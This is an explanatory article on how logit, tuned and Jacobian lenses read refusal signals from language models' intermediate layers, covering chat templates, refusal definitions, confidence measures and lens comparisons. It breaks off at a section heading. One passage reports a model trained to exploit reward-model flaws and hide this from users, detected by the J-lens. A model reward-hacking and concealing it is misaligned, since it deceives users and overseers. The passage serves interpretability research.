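# What the logit lens shows about a language model's decision to refuse

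## How a language model scores the next word, and what counts as a refusal

A large language model is a program that continues text. It scores every word or piece of a word in a fixed vocabulary as a possible continuation, and the software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers train the models behind chat assistants to answer most requests and refuse some, such as requests for help with a crime. A model produces a refusal the same way as any other reply, one scored word at a time, so researchers look for it in the scores. One of their tools is the logit lens, which reads such scores from a model's middle layers as well as from its end. How much these readings can show depends on where the scores come from and what counts as a refusal.

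### From a request to a set of scores

Suppose a café owner types into a chat assistant: "Write a five-star review of my café, as if from a customer." Some models might refuse even this mild request because the review would be fake.

The model's tokenizer, a small program, first splits the request into tokens, the units a language model reads and writes. Each token is a word or a piece of a word. A common word such as "my" is usually one token, while a rarer word may be several.

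Before the model receives a request, software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that marks where the user's message begins and ends and where the assistant's reply starts. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), all the stages of training that turn a raw model into an assistant rely on this formatting. Templates differ between models. Of the five listed in *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026), the one for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has marker tokens around every message, while the one for DeepSeek-7B-Chat has little more than the plain words "User" and "Assistant".

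These markers affect whether the model refuses. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) removed the template tokens that follow the user's instruction. On a set of harmful requests, Llama 3 Instruct 8B's refusal rate fell from 96 to 58.9 percent, and Llama 2 Chat 7B's fell from 100 to 85.3 percent. Scores read with the wrong template therefore come from a model that behaves differently from the one people use.

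Inside the model, each token position starts with a vector, a long list of numbers that stands for the token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer in two steps:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

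Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $i$ when layer $l$ begins. The attention step (Attn) brings in information from that position and the ones before it. The MLP, a small neural network, then processes only the vector at position $i$. Each step adds its result to the vector, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. Information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so the last token of the template is the first position where the model can draw on the entire prompt. The model predicts the first token of the reply from the vector at that position.

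After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the vectors from earlier layers. Northeastern University's *Week 1*, a set of course notes on the inner workings of language models, uses the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", for which the model predicts "trumpet". For this prompt, the logit lens gives "thing", then "jazz", then "horn" at earlier layers.

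### From scores to words

Logits can be negative and have no fixed scale. The softmax function converts them into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and $T$ is the temperature, equal to 1 unless someone changes it. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, because the extra factor cancels. Only differences count: token $i$ is $e^{(z_i-z_j)/T}$ times as probable as token $j$. A logit of 20 for the token "I" is thus uninformative until one knows what the other tokens scored.

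The logits are divided by the temperature before the exponential is taken. A low temperature widens the gaps between the tokens' scores, and a high one narrows them. The table shows this for an invented vocabulary of three possible first tokens.

| First token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 4 | 87.9% | 70.5% | 54.7% |
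| "Here" | 3 | 11.9% | 25.9% | 33.1% |
| "The" | 1 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 12.2% |

Temperature does not change the ranking of the tokens. Under greedy decoding, the software takes the token with the highest score, so the café owner's reply would begin with "I" every time. Under sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so at temperature 1 about one reply in four would begin with "Here".

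The selected token is added to the text, and the model computes new logits for the next position from the extended text. This repeats until the model produces a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. An early token can affect everything after it. If the reply starts with "Here", a review naturally follows, whereas "I" could lead to either "can't write fake reviews" or "'d be happy to help".

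### What counts as a refusal

Refusal is a property of the complete response, not of any step in the loop, so someone has to read the response to label it. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tells annotators to read the entire response, work out exactly what the user asked for, and check whether the response delivers it. Annotators disregard what the response says about itself, since models sometimes announce a refusal and then provide the material, or say they will comply and then don't provide it. Two annotators following this rule agreed on all 100 responses in a validation set, and a judge model, GPT-5.5, matched the final human labels on 95.

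Openings can mislead in the same way. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, collected refusals that begin as if the model were complying, for example "I can help you with creative writing, but I cannot generate fake reviews". Their rubric for this work labels the stance of the first clause separately from how much of the request the whole response fulfils. Its terms for the stance of an opening also serve to describe complete responses. For the café owner, the possibilities look like this:

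- Explicit refusal, which declines in so many words: "I can't write a review that pretends to come from a customer."
- Deflection, which moves to something else without declining: "It sounds as if you care a lot about your café. What do your regulars like best?"
- Pushback on the premise, which disputes the request or something it takes for granted: "A review written by the owner isn't a customer review."
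- Partial help, which delivers some of what the user asked for: a headline and one opening sentence, with the rest left to the owner.
- Full compliance: the finished review, five stars included.

Explicit refusals and finished reviews are easy to classify, but researchers differ over the responses in between. Li and colleagues count a deflection that leaves the owner without a review as implicit non-compliance. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, likewise counts a safety-focused redirection as a refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) separates deflection from formal refusal, and its results show how much this choice can affect the measured refusal rate. In one experiment on Gemma-2-9B-IT, removing a component of the model's internal state changed the responses to one group of prompts from 65 percent formal refusal and 35 percent deflection to 40 percent formal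 refusal, 50 percent deflection and 10 percent neither. The refusal rate fell by 25 percentage points if only formal refusals count, but by 10 if deflections count too.

The term "partial compliance" has two meanings. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, use it for a response that appears cooperative but stays deliberately vague or incomplete, which they count as a kind of refusal. Li and colleagues use it only for a response that delivers a recognisable part of what the user asked for, and they keep it separate from non-compliance. A half-written café review would be a refusal in the first study but not in the second.

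A quicker method is to search the response for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues label a response a refusal if it contains any phrase from a list, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and they acknowledge that this works best on memorised formulas. The method would miss the deflection and the pushback above. It would also label a finished review a refusal if the customer in it writes "I'm sorry I didn't find this place sooner".

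In 2 percent of the cases that Li and colleagues collected, an error message indicated that a safety filter had stopped the request. A user might well call this a refusal, but the model produced no reply to label, and its token scores cannot explain a separate filter's decision.

### Three meanings of confidence

When someone remarks that a model was "95 percent confident in refusing", the number may refer to quite different things.

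A model's confidence may refer to how concentrated its next-token distribution is. In an example from *SDialog* (2025), a software toolkit for building and evaluating dialogue systems, Llama 3 8B Instruct gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token of its replies to a set of harmful requests. For harmless requests, the probabilities were spread more evenly. Softmax gives these probabilities directly, but they measure confidence in a token rather than in a refusal, so a distribution equally concentrated on "Here" would count as equally confident. The distribution can also be spread out when only the wording is uncertain, as when the probability is divided among "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" and all of them lead to refusals.

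The number may instead describe how likely the whole response is to refuse. If $x$ is the prompt and $R$ the set of all complete responses that count as refusals, this probability is

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid x) = \sum_{y \in R} \; \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The product multiplies the probability of each token $y_t$ given the prompt and the tokens before it, and the sum adds the resulting probabilities of all possible refusals. There are far too many possible responses to compute the sum, so researchers sample replies from the model and count the refusals.

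The probability that the response as a whole refuses can vary widely even when the first-token scores are identical. In the invented table at temperature 1, "I" has a probability of 70.5 percent. If 90 percent of the replies that open with "I" refuse, and 5 percent of those with other openings do, the overall probability of refusal is about 65 percent. If only half of the replies that open with "I" refuse, because the others continue "I'd be happy to", the overall probability drops to about 37 percent.

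A model can refuse a prompt in one run and answer it in another. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters, 20 times each at temperatures from 0 to 1, and had a judge model label every response as refusing, partly answering or complying. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the prompts received more than one label. Even in the greedy runs, the label changed for 5 to 12 percent of prompts, which Larsen attributes to small numerical differences in the hardware and to inconsistency in the judge. Howard and colleagues tested seven models at temperatures up to 2. Depending on the model, 14.5 to 38.2 percent of the prompts it refused under greedy decoding got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples. The probability of a refusal therefore depends on the temperature and on how refusal is defined.

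Confidence can also mean how sure the model is that refusing is right. This would be an assessment of the request, which the softmax output does not contain. The usual way to measure something similar is to ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a number. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) treats this verbalised confidence as a different measure from the probability a model gives to its answer tokens. The two seem to differ in more than phrasing. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found internal representations that account for much of the variation in stated confidence beyond what token probabilities explain. They studied confidence in the quality of an answer, so the result applies to refusals only by analogy.

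A model can give a refusing word a high score without internally representing the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found more direct evidence of this by examining harmless requests that models had wrongly refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the internal states for these requests mostly resembled those for harmless requests that the models had answered.

### Three claims about a refusal

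A set of scores taken just before a reply begins can prompt three claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before.

The most modest claim about refusal is that a refusal word is likely to come next. Once someone has chosen which words count, the softmax at that single position gives their probabilities. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for instance, takes "I" as the sign of refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, and "I" or "As" in Qwen3-8B, because these models' most frequent refusals begin with those words. The choice has to suit the model and the kind of request, since ordinary answers can also begin with "I".

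A stronger claim is that the response will refuse. This predicts text that does not exist yet, so testing it requires letting the model finish and labeling the result. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared chat models' first-token scores with their full written answers to multiple-choice questions and found that the scores heavily misrepresented the answers. Those were older models doing a different task, so the size of the mismatch may differ for refusals. But first-token scores can still misrepresent whether a response refuses, because the model writes one token at a time and the scores cover only the first.

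People most want to claim that the model decided to refuse at a particular layer or position. To make that claim testable, we can reasonably define "decided" to mean that the internal state at that place determines the outcome, so that changing the state would change whether the response refuses. High scores do not establish this. Howard and colleagues applied the logit lens to the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in 17 replies that opened with a refusal, and found that "sorry" became the top prediction at layer 22 or 23. They add that this does not identify a causal decision point. Earlier layers, or the state at an earlier token, may already have determined the refusal. To find out, a researcher has to alter the state at a given place and see whether the model still refuses.

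## Choosing a lens for the intermediate layers

Howard and colleagues found "sorry" at the top of the predictions in layer 22 or 23 of a 28-layer model, but the model itself doesn't produce scores at those layers. They used a lens, which is any method that turns a vector from an earlier layer into scores over the vocabulary. The logit lens leaves the vector unchanged, the tuned lens applies a trained correction, and the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, applies a correction calculated from the model's derivatives. These lenses can give different words for the same vector, so a statement such as "the refusal appears at layer 22" means little unless we know which lens was used.

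All of these lenses require the model's internal vectors, so an outsider can use them on a model with published weights but not on one that a company offers only through a chat page.

### The logit lens

The logit lens comes from *interpreting GPT*, a blog post of 2020 in which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist examined GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. If $h_\ell$ is the residual-stream vector at layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix, the lens is

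$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here "norm" is the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector before the model computes token scores from it. To take a reading, one picks a layer and a token position, normalises the vector there, multiplies it by $W_U$ and applies the softmax. The lens needs no training, and each reading takes one matrix multiplication.

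In GPT-2, the logit lens mostly produced words that made sense. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, later ones gave words of the right kind, and the distribution was often close to the model's final output well before the last layer. After the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", which later layers changed to the correct "oregressive". But the depth at which the right word appeared varied with the text. When a passage repeated a phrase that ended in "plasma", the model predicted the second "plasma" correctly, but the lens showed it only in the very last layers.

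The method can work because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the final logits in terms of any earlier vector:

$$\text{final logits} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L} F_k(h_k)\Big)$$

where $F_k(h_k)$ is what layer $k$ adds. The logit lens sets the whole sum to zero. This assumes that the vector stays readable without the later additions, and that every layer writes in the coordinates that the unembedding uses at the end.

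A model doesn't have to satisfy the second assumption. As nostalgebraist points out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly the same outputs as GPT-2, but the lens would show only gibberish. According to the post, GPT-2 doesn't do this because adding to a vector tends to preserve its coordinates, and because a common training penalty on large weights favors many small changes over a few big ones. Gibberish at layer 8 may therefore mean either that the model has no prediction there yet or that its prediction is in a form the lens can't convert.

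### Failures on newer models

In 2021 nostalgebraist tried the lens on more models, including the open GPT-Neo family, and needed a variant to make some of them readable. The variant passed the vector through the model's last layer before scoring it. According to Belrose and colleagues, this only partly helped with GPT-Neo. In their example from the 2.7-billion-parameter version, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

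They found a different failure in two other open models, BLOOM and OPT 125M. In more than half the layers, the lens's top token was often the one the model had just read rather than a plausible continuation. At the end of a chat template, a lens with this fault would tend to return the template's last token, whatever the model was about to write.

A lens can also give plausible words and still be wrong on average. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

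$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p$ is the model's final distribution and $q$ is the lens's distribution. Each term compares the two probabilities of one token and weights the comparison by the token's probability under $p$. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. In the earlier example with an invented vocabulary of three tokens, the final probabilities are 70.5 percent for "I", 25.9 percent for "Here" and 3.5 percent for "The". If a lens at layer 10 gives these tokens 25, 50 and 25 percent, the divergence is about 0.71 bits. If it gives them 40, 40 and 20 percent at layer 20, the divergence falls to about 0.33 bits. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Swapping $p$ and $q$ changes the result, so the order has to be stated.

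Belrose and colleagues measured a lens's bias by averaging its predictions and the model's final outputs over a whole dataset, then comparing the two averages. Errors that go in different directions on different texts cancel, leaving the lens's constant preference for some words over others. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. In Pythia, a different model family, the final outputs of the smallest and largest models they compared (160 million and 12 billion parameters) differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

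Such a bias could look like a refusal. If the lens gives "I" too much probability at layer 15 on every prompt, then a high score for "I" there on a harmful prompt is not evidence of a refusal. The remedy is to compare that score with the scores at the same layer and position on requests that the model answers.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens to repair these faults. It applies a learned correction at each layer before the usual normalisation and unembedding:

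$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ represents what the later layers add on average, which the logit lens leaves out. The matrix $A_\ell$ converts the coordinates of layer $\ell$ into those of the last layer. Belrose and colleagues found that these coordinates change with depth, and that a few dimensions with very large values, unevenly distributed across the layers, can distort a direct reading.

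Training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, leaving the model fixed, to reduce the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final distribution at each position in a body of text. Because the target is the model's output and not the true next word, training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts about language that the model hasn't learned. It does reward predicting the output from anything in the vector that correlates with that output, which leads to the main objection below.

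Training these lenses takes a moderate amount of compute. Belrose and colleagues trained theirs on about 66 million tokens (250 steps of 262,144 tokens each). For vectors the size of GPT-2's, each layer's matrix has about 2.6 million entries, while a separate unembedding for each layer would need about 80 million. In tests on models of up to 20 billion parameters, their lenses predicted the text better than the logit lens did and had much less bias.

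Refusal is mostly a product of the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so it matters whether a lens trained on the raw model still fits the assistant. Belrose and colleagues trained one lens on LLaMA 13B and another on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it, and used both to read Vicuna. They found no significant difference on a dataset of conversations about helpful and harmful requests. On general text, the LLaMA lens was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than the Vicuna lens was. These results are averages over whole texts, so a lens could fit well on average and still be wrong at the one position in a reply where a refusal begins.

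In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) compared the two lenses at all twelve layers of GPT-2 Small, numbered from 0. The figures are the share of 204,800 tokens of encyclopedia text for which the lens's top word was correct.

| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (first) | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 12.6% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| 11 (last) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

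Both lenses score 39 percent at the last layer because they match the model's own output there. "Correct" must therefore mean the word that came next in the text, since both lenses would score 100 percent at that layer if it meant agreement with the model's output. The tuned lens scores higher at every other layer, and the gap is widest at layer 6, at 8.2 points. These results come from a single-author preprint by Balogh that tested one small, old model on one kind of text, but the pattern agrees with what Belrose and colleagues saw in larger models.

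The top word in a middle layer may not be the word the model finally outputs. In the same data, the tuned lens ranked the correct word first at some layer for 47 percent of tokens, but the model's final output was correct for only 39 percent. For about one token in twelve, the correct word reached the top and was later displaced. The same could happen to a refusal word that ranks first at layer 8.

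### The Jacobian lens

A lens that predicts the final output well may reveal little about the model's intermediate computations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Anthropic, introduces the J-lens to address this problem. Its correction comes from measuring how changes in an intermediate vector affect the model's later output.

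The measurement uses derivatives. Suppose that raising the first number in the vector at layer 10 by 0.01 raises the third number in the final vector by 0.02. The derivative for that pair of numbers is 2. The Jacobian matrix is the table of such derivatives for every pair. The J-lens averages many of these tables:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

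Here $t$ is the position of the intermediate vector, and $t'$ is the same position or any later one, because a vector can influence later outputs through attention. The average runs over all such pairs in 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, sampled to resemble the model's original training data. The reading is then

$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

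If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, this is the logit lens again.

The derivatives are averaged because, in any single text, they mix the model's general tendency to say a word with the particular use that the text makes of it. Over many texts the particular uses average out, and the top words are those that the vector would dispose the model to say, now or later, across contexts. This assumes that the effect of small nudges in ordinary text also describes the effect of a whole vector in the prompt under study, which might be a chat request quite unlike that text.

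Computing $J_\ell$ takes one backward pass per text for each number in the final vector, though in practice many passes run together. The computation is needed only once per model, and each reading then takes one extra matrix multiplication. Gurnee and colleagues report that a lens computed from as few as 10 texts did better than the other two lenses on their tests, and that adding more texts helped modestly. They have published their code, and the website Neuronpedia hosts readings for open models.

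One of their examples shows how far a J-lens reading can be from the next word. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic chat model, to work out 3² − 2 without writing it out while copying a sentence about an old painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic" at earlier layers, then "nine" and then "seven" at later ones. In the final layers it gave "edly", the rest of the word the model was copying, and none of the arithmetic appeared in the output.

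### Concerns that appear before the reply

The J-lens has also picked up safety concerns before the model begins its reply. Gurnee and colleagues gave a chat model a message in which the user reports taking Tylenol and says that "all my pain is gone". The dose was a normal 1,000 mg in one version and a dangerous 8,000 mg in the other. They took a reading at the word "is", before the user had asked for anything. The top words included "safely", "safe" and "maximum" for the normal dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the overdose.

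Gurnee and colleagues repeated the reading on the base model, which had only learned to continue text. Its top words were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses, though the base and chat models gave similar replies. The researchers found the same pattern in small sets of other prompts, including nine in which the user mentions a bereavement in passing. The chat model's readings tended to include words of sympathy during the user's message, while the base model's mostly did so only once the reply had begun.

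A lens reading taken only at the start of the reply could show a safety concern that had already been present for dozens of tokens, and someone might mistake that point for the moment the concern arose. A safety word in the lens also doesn't necessarily mean the model will refuse, since an assistant can recognise an overdose and respond with advice. The base model gave a similar reply without the early warning words.

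In another experiment, the J-lens reading suggested an objection, but the model usually went along with the answer it had been given. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the opening of its answer for it, selecting the option it had rejected. Right after that opening, "BUT" in capitals scored high in the J-lens, far higher than when they had written in the preferred option. The model still went on to argue for the rejected option in 88 percent of cases. In 11 percent it ended its turn, and it never switched to defending its original choice. Finding "however" or "cannot" in the middle layers of a model that is about to answer a request may therefore not mean that it will refuse.

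### What each lens leaves out

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. In one example, reaching the answer "red" requires the intermediate step "Mars". With increasing depth, the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but produced meaningless fragments below about 58 percent of the model's depth. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 percent onward, with "Mars" only at lower ranks. Across the six sets, the J-lens recovered the intermediate word most reliably and the tuned lens least reliably, though the J-lens's lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets.

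The tuned lens skips to the answer because it is trained to match the final output at every layer. This isn't a fault if the question is how early one can predict the output from the internal state. When Gurnee and colleagues scored the lenses by how closely they matched the model's next-token distribution, the tuned lens did best at every depth, and the J-lens did worse than even the logit lens through most of the model. Each lens does best on the measure closest to the way it was built, and in both papers the researchers who compared the lenses had built the one that won.

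The early layers are a more serious problem for the tuned lens. Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix $A_\ell$ changed almost nothing, and its whole advantage over the logit lens came from the constant $b_\ell$. Because $b_\ell$ is the same for every prompt, that advantage reflects which words are common rather than a better reading of the vector. If GPT-2 Small behaves the same way, much of the tuned lens's six-point lead at the first layer also comes from the constant. When a tuned lens gives "I" in the first few layers of a chat model, it may do so only because "I" is a frequent word. One can check this by replacing a request for bomb-making instructions with one for a birthday poem and seeing whether the lens still gives "I".

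Belrose and colleagues partly answer the objection that the tuned lens only finds correlations. They identified the directions in the vector that most affect the lens's output, removed them from the model, and found that the model's own output tended to depend heavily on them too. Gurnee and colleagues ran related tests on intermediate words. On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens's directions changed the output about twice as much as removing those of either other lens. So the tuned lens does find directions the model uses, but the J-lens seems better at finding the ones behind a particular intermediate step.

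In about the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, J-lens readings are noisy and mostly uninterpretable, as are those of the other lenses. In the last few layers, they become predictions of the next token. In the layers between, the top words at some positions are still uninterpretable. The J-lens also captures only a small part of what the model's vectors hold, since a combination of the few dozen words active at a time accounts for at most a tenth of the vectors' variation. The 2020 post had already described the logit lens as showing only some of what is going on. The absence of refusal words from a lens is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't preparing to refuse.

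Still, the J-lens can reveal what the logit lens misses at the start of a reply. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models (programs that score responses during training) and to hide this aim from users. When the model began its replies to ordinary questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", the J-lens's top 25 words included "reward" and "bias". The logit lens gave neither word there.

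### Why the early readings are noisy

The noise in the early layers could mean that they hold nothing the model could put into words, or that they do hold such content but the J-lens can't read it. Gurnee and colleagues leave the question open. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically how the lens could cause the noise.

They compare the averaged Jacobian with the best possible linear approximation. Let $f(h)$ be the average final vector that follows from an intermediate vector $h$, over the present and later positions. The straight-line fit with the smallest squared error has the slope

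$$W^* = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(h),h\big)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

which is the ordinary regression slope, extended to vectors. The J-lens uses the average of the local slopes, $\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)]$, and these need not be equal. To connect them, Yan and colleagues integrate by parts, which turns an average of derivatives into an average involving the probability density $p(h)$ of the vectors:

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(h)\,s(h)^\top\big], \qquad s(h) = \nabla \log p(h)$$

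If the vectors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then $s(h) = -\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$. Substituting this gives $\mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\Sigma^{-1}$, which equals $W^*$. So for Gaussian vectors, the J-lens is the best linear fit to what the model will produce.

A one-dimensional example shows what goes wrong when the inputs aren't Gaussian. Let $f(h) = h^2$, which has slope $2h$. If $h$ is Gaussian with mean 1, the average slope and the regression slope are both 2. If $h$ instead follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, which has a long right tail, the average slope is still 2 but the regression slope is 4. Even the best-fitting line can't match $f$ exactly, because $f$ is curved. The J-lens therefore has one error because its inputs aren't Gaussian and another because the rest of the model isn't linear.

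Yan and colleagues measured both errors in Qwen3-8B, an open model, and found that they shrank as the layer got closer to the output. This fits the noisy first third, since an early vector still has to pass through most of the model's nonlinear processing. It shows that the J-lens would have trouble finding readable words in the early layers, but doesn't prove that those layers contain any. The results come from one model, and Yan and colleagues describe the work as unfinished.

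There is also some evidence that the model's processing changes at about the depth where the readings become clear. Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and followed the mixture through the layers, using a measure that doesn't involve the J-lens. In the early layers, the internal state reflected the proportions of the blend. From about 38 percent of the depth, it was close to one country or the other, with a sharp switch between them. We don't know whether a judgement about a request settles at the same depth as the choice of country, so it is safest to treat early readings as missing data.

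The J-lens formula averages effects on all later outputs, but Yan and colleagues also found that in Qwen3-8B a small fraction of position pairs accounted for most of the total effect. Many of these pairs linked a position to its own next token or one close by. Others involved a few positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones. When the team built the lens from only the strongest 20 percent of pairs, intermediate concepts appeared in the top ten at an average of about 22 places per prompt, up from about 19.

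They then tried and failed to separate the lens's two functions, predicting nearby words and revealing concepts. Leaving out each position's effect on its own next-token prediction weakened both functions, and keeping only that effect also reduced the number of concepts found. So a "sorry" in the J-lens just before the reply could mean that the model is about to write "sorry" or that it is disposed to apologise later, and the lens can't show which.

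### Refusals longer than one token

Every lens described so far scores single tokens, so none can show which reply an "I" belongs to. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the J-lens, where the concept of a prompt injection (an instruction hidden in text that the model reads) appears as the separate words "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to put together.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) offers a way around this, called Concept Lens. It first takes high-ranking tokens from an existing lens, such as "black", and has the model complete each into a phrase that suits the prompt, such as "black hole". It then places each candidate phrase in a fixed, neutral text, records the internal state the phrase produces, and scores how well this state matches the original vector. The scores rank whole phrases together with single tokens.

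Gong and colleagues tested this on 2,400 fill-in-the-blank prompts with five open models of between 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each prompt required a phrase as an unstated intermediate step. The method ranked the right phrase in the top ten for 36.6 percent of prompts when built on the J-lens, and for 54.5 percent when built on R-lens, another single-token lens. Template Lens, which needs a fixed list of phrases in advance, did so for 21.7 percent.

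Most of the misses occurred because the method never proposed the right phrase. When Gong and colleagues added the right phrase to the candidates, it ranked in the top ten for 80.2 to 98.8 percent of prompts, depending on the model and the underlying lens. This could make the method useful for studying refusals, since a researcher can list the usual phrases beforehand. But the tests used things such as black holes, and "I can't help with that" may not leave as clear a trace, because it is a way of speaking rather than a thing.

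### How often the methods agree

One can also test a lens by taking the same measurement with another method. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this while studying how early a model settles on its answer to a benchmark question. They used the logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer at each step of nine models' written reasoning.

Li, Yang and colleagues compared the logit lens with Patchscopes, a method that inserts an internal vector into a different prompt and has the model describe what the vector contains. The two methods agreed on 75.6 percent of steps at middle depth and 74.7 percent at the final layer. In almost all the disagreements, only Patchscopes found the answer. The logit lens signalled an answer that Patchscopes missed in 0.0 percent of steps at middle depth and 1.5 percent at the final layer. They conclude that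 the logit lens is conservative and seldom gives a false alarm.

The final-layer figure is odd because the logit lens there gives the model's own next-token distribution, so it can't misrepresent it. Patchscopes presumably picks up answers that the vector contains but that the model isn't about to write. It may also produce answers that the vector doesn't contain because, as Gong and colleagues note, its descriptions can follow familiar word associations instead of the inserted vector.

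A tuned lens agreed with the logit lens far more often, on at least 99.2 percent of cases in four combinations of model and benchmark. But the check compared only yes-or-no judgements on whether the model had settled on the answer, and two lenses can agree on that while giving quite different distributions. Agreement is also easy to reach if most steps are a clear "no".

None of these checks involved refusals. The correct answer to a benchmark question is known in advance and is often a single token, whereas a refusal can begin in several ways. The figures suggest that the logit lens rarely shows an answer that isn't present in the layer, but its error rate for refusals would need to be measured separately.

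### Matching the lens to the question

The logit lens is the sensible choice for a first look at a refusal because it needs no preparation and Gurnee and colleagues found it very useful in practice. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, its readings begin to make sense at around 60 percent of the model's depth and become more like the J-lens's in later layers. Howard and colleagues found "sorry" at about 80 percent of the depth of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If the logit lens works similarly in both models, that depth is within the range where its readings are reasonably good. But the absence of "sorry" at layer 10 of Qwen could be a failure of the lens.

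| Question | Lens | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| In the later layers, when does a refusal word take the lead? | Logit lens | Bias toward certain words; compare with answered requests |
| How early can one predict the first word of the reply? | Tuned lens | Early readings that are the same for every request |
| What has the model registered about the request, such as danger or fakery? | J-lens | Concerns that never affect the reply |
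| Is a whole phrase present, such as "prompt injection"? | Concept Lens | Phrases that the method fails to propose |

The choice depends on what one wants to learn from the café owner's request for a fake review. To find the layer at which "I" overtakes "Here", one would use the logit lens, or a tuned lens if the change seems to happen early. To find out whether the model represents the review as fake, one would apply the J-lens to the middle layers, starting with the owner's own words. The output might include "fake" or "fraud", but that wouldn't show whether the model refuses or whether this representation is the cause. In the last few layers, the lenses all converge on the next token, so there is no reason to use one that takes more compute than the logit lens.

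## Choosing the position and the words that stand for refusal

To study the café owner's request with a lens, a researcher has to choose which position to read and which words to count as refusal. A mistake in either choice can give a plausible number that measures something other than refusal.

### The last token before the reply

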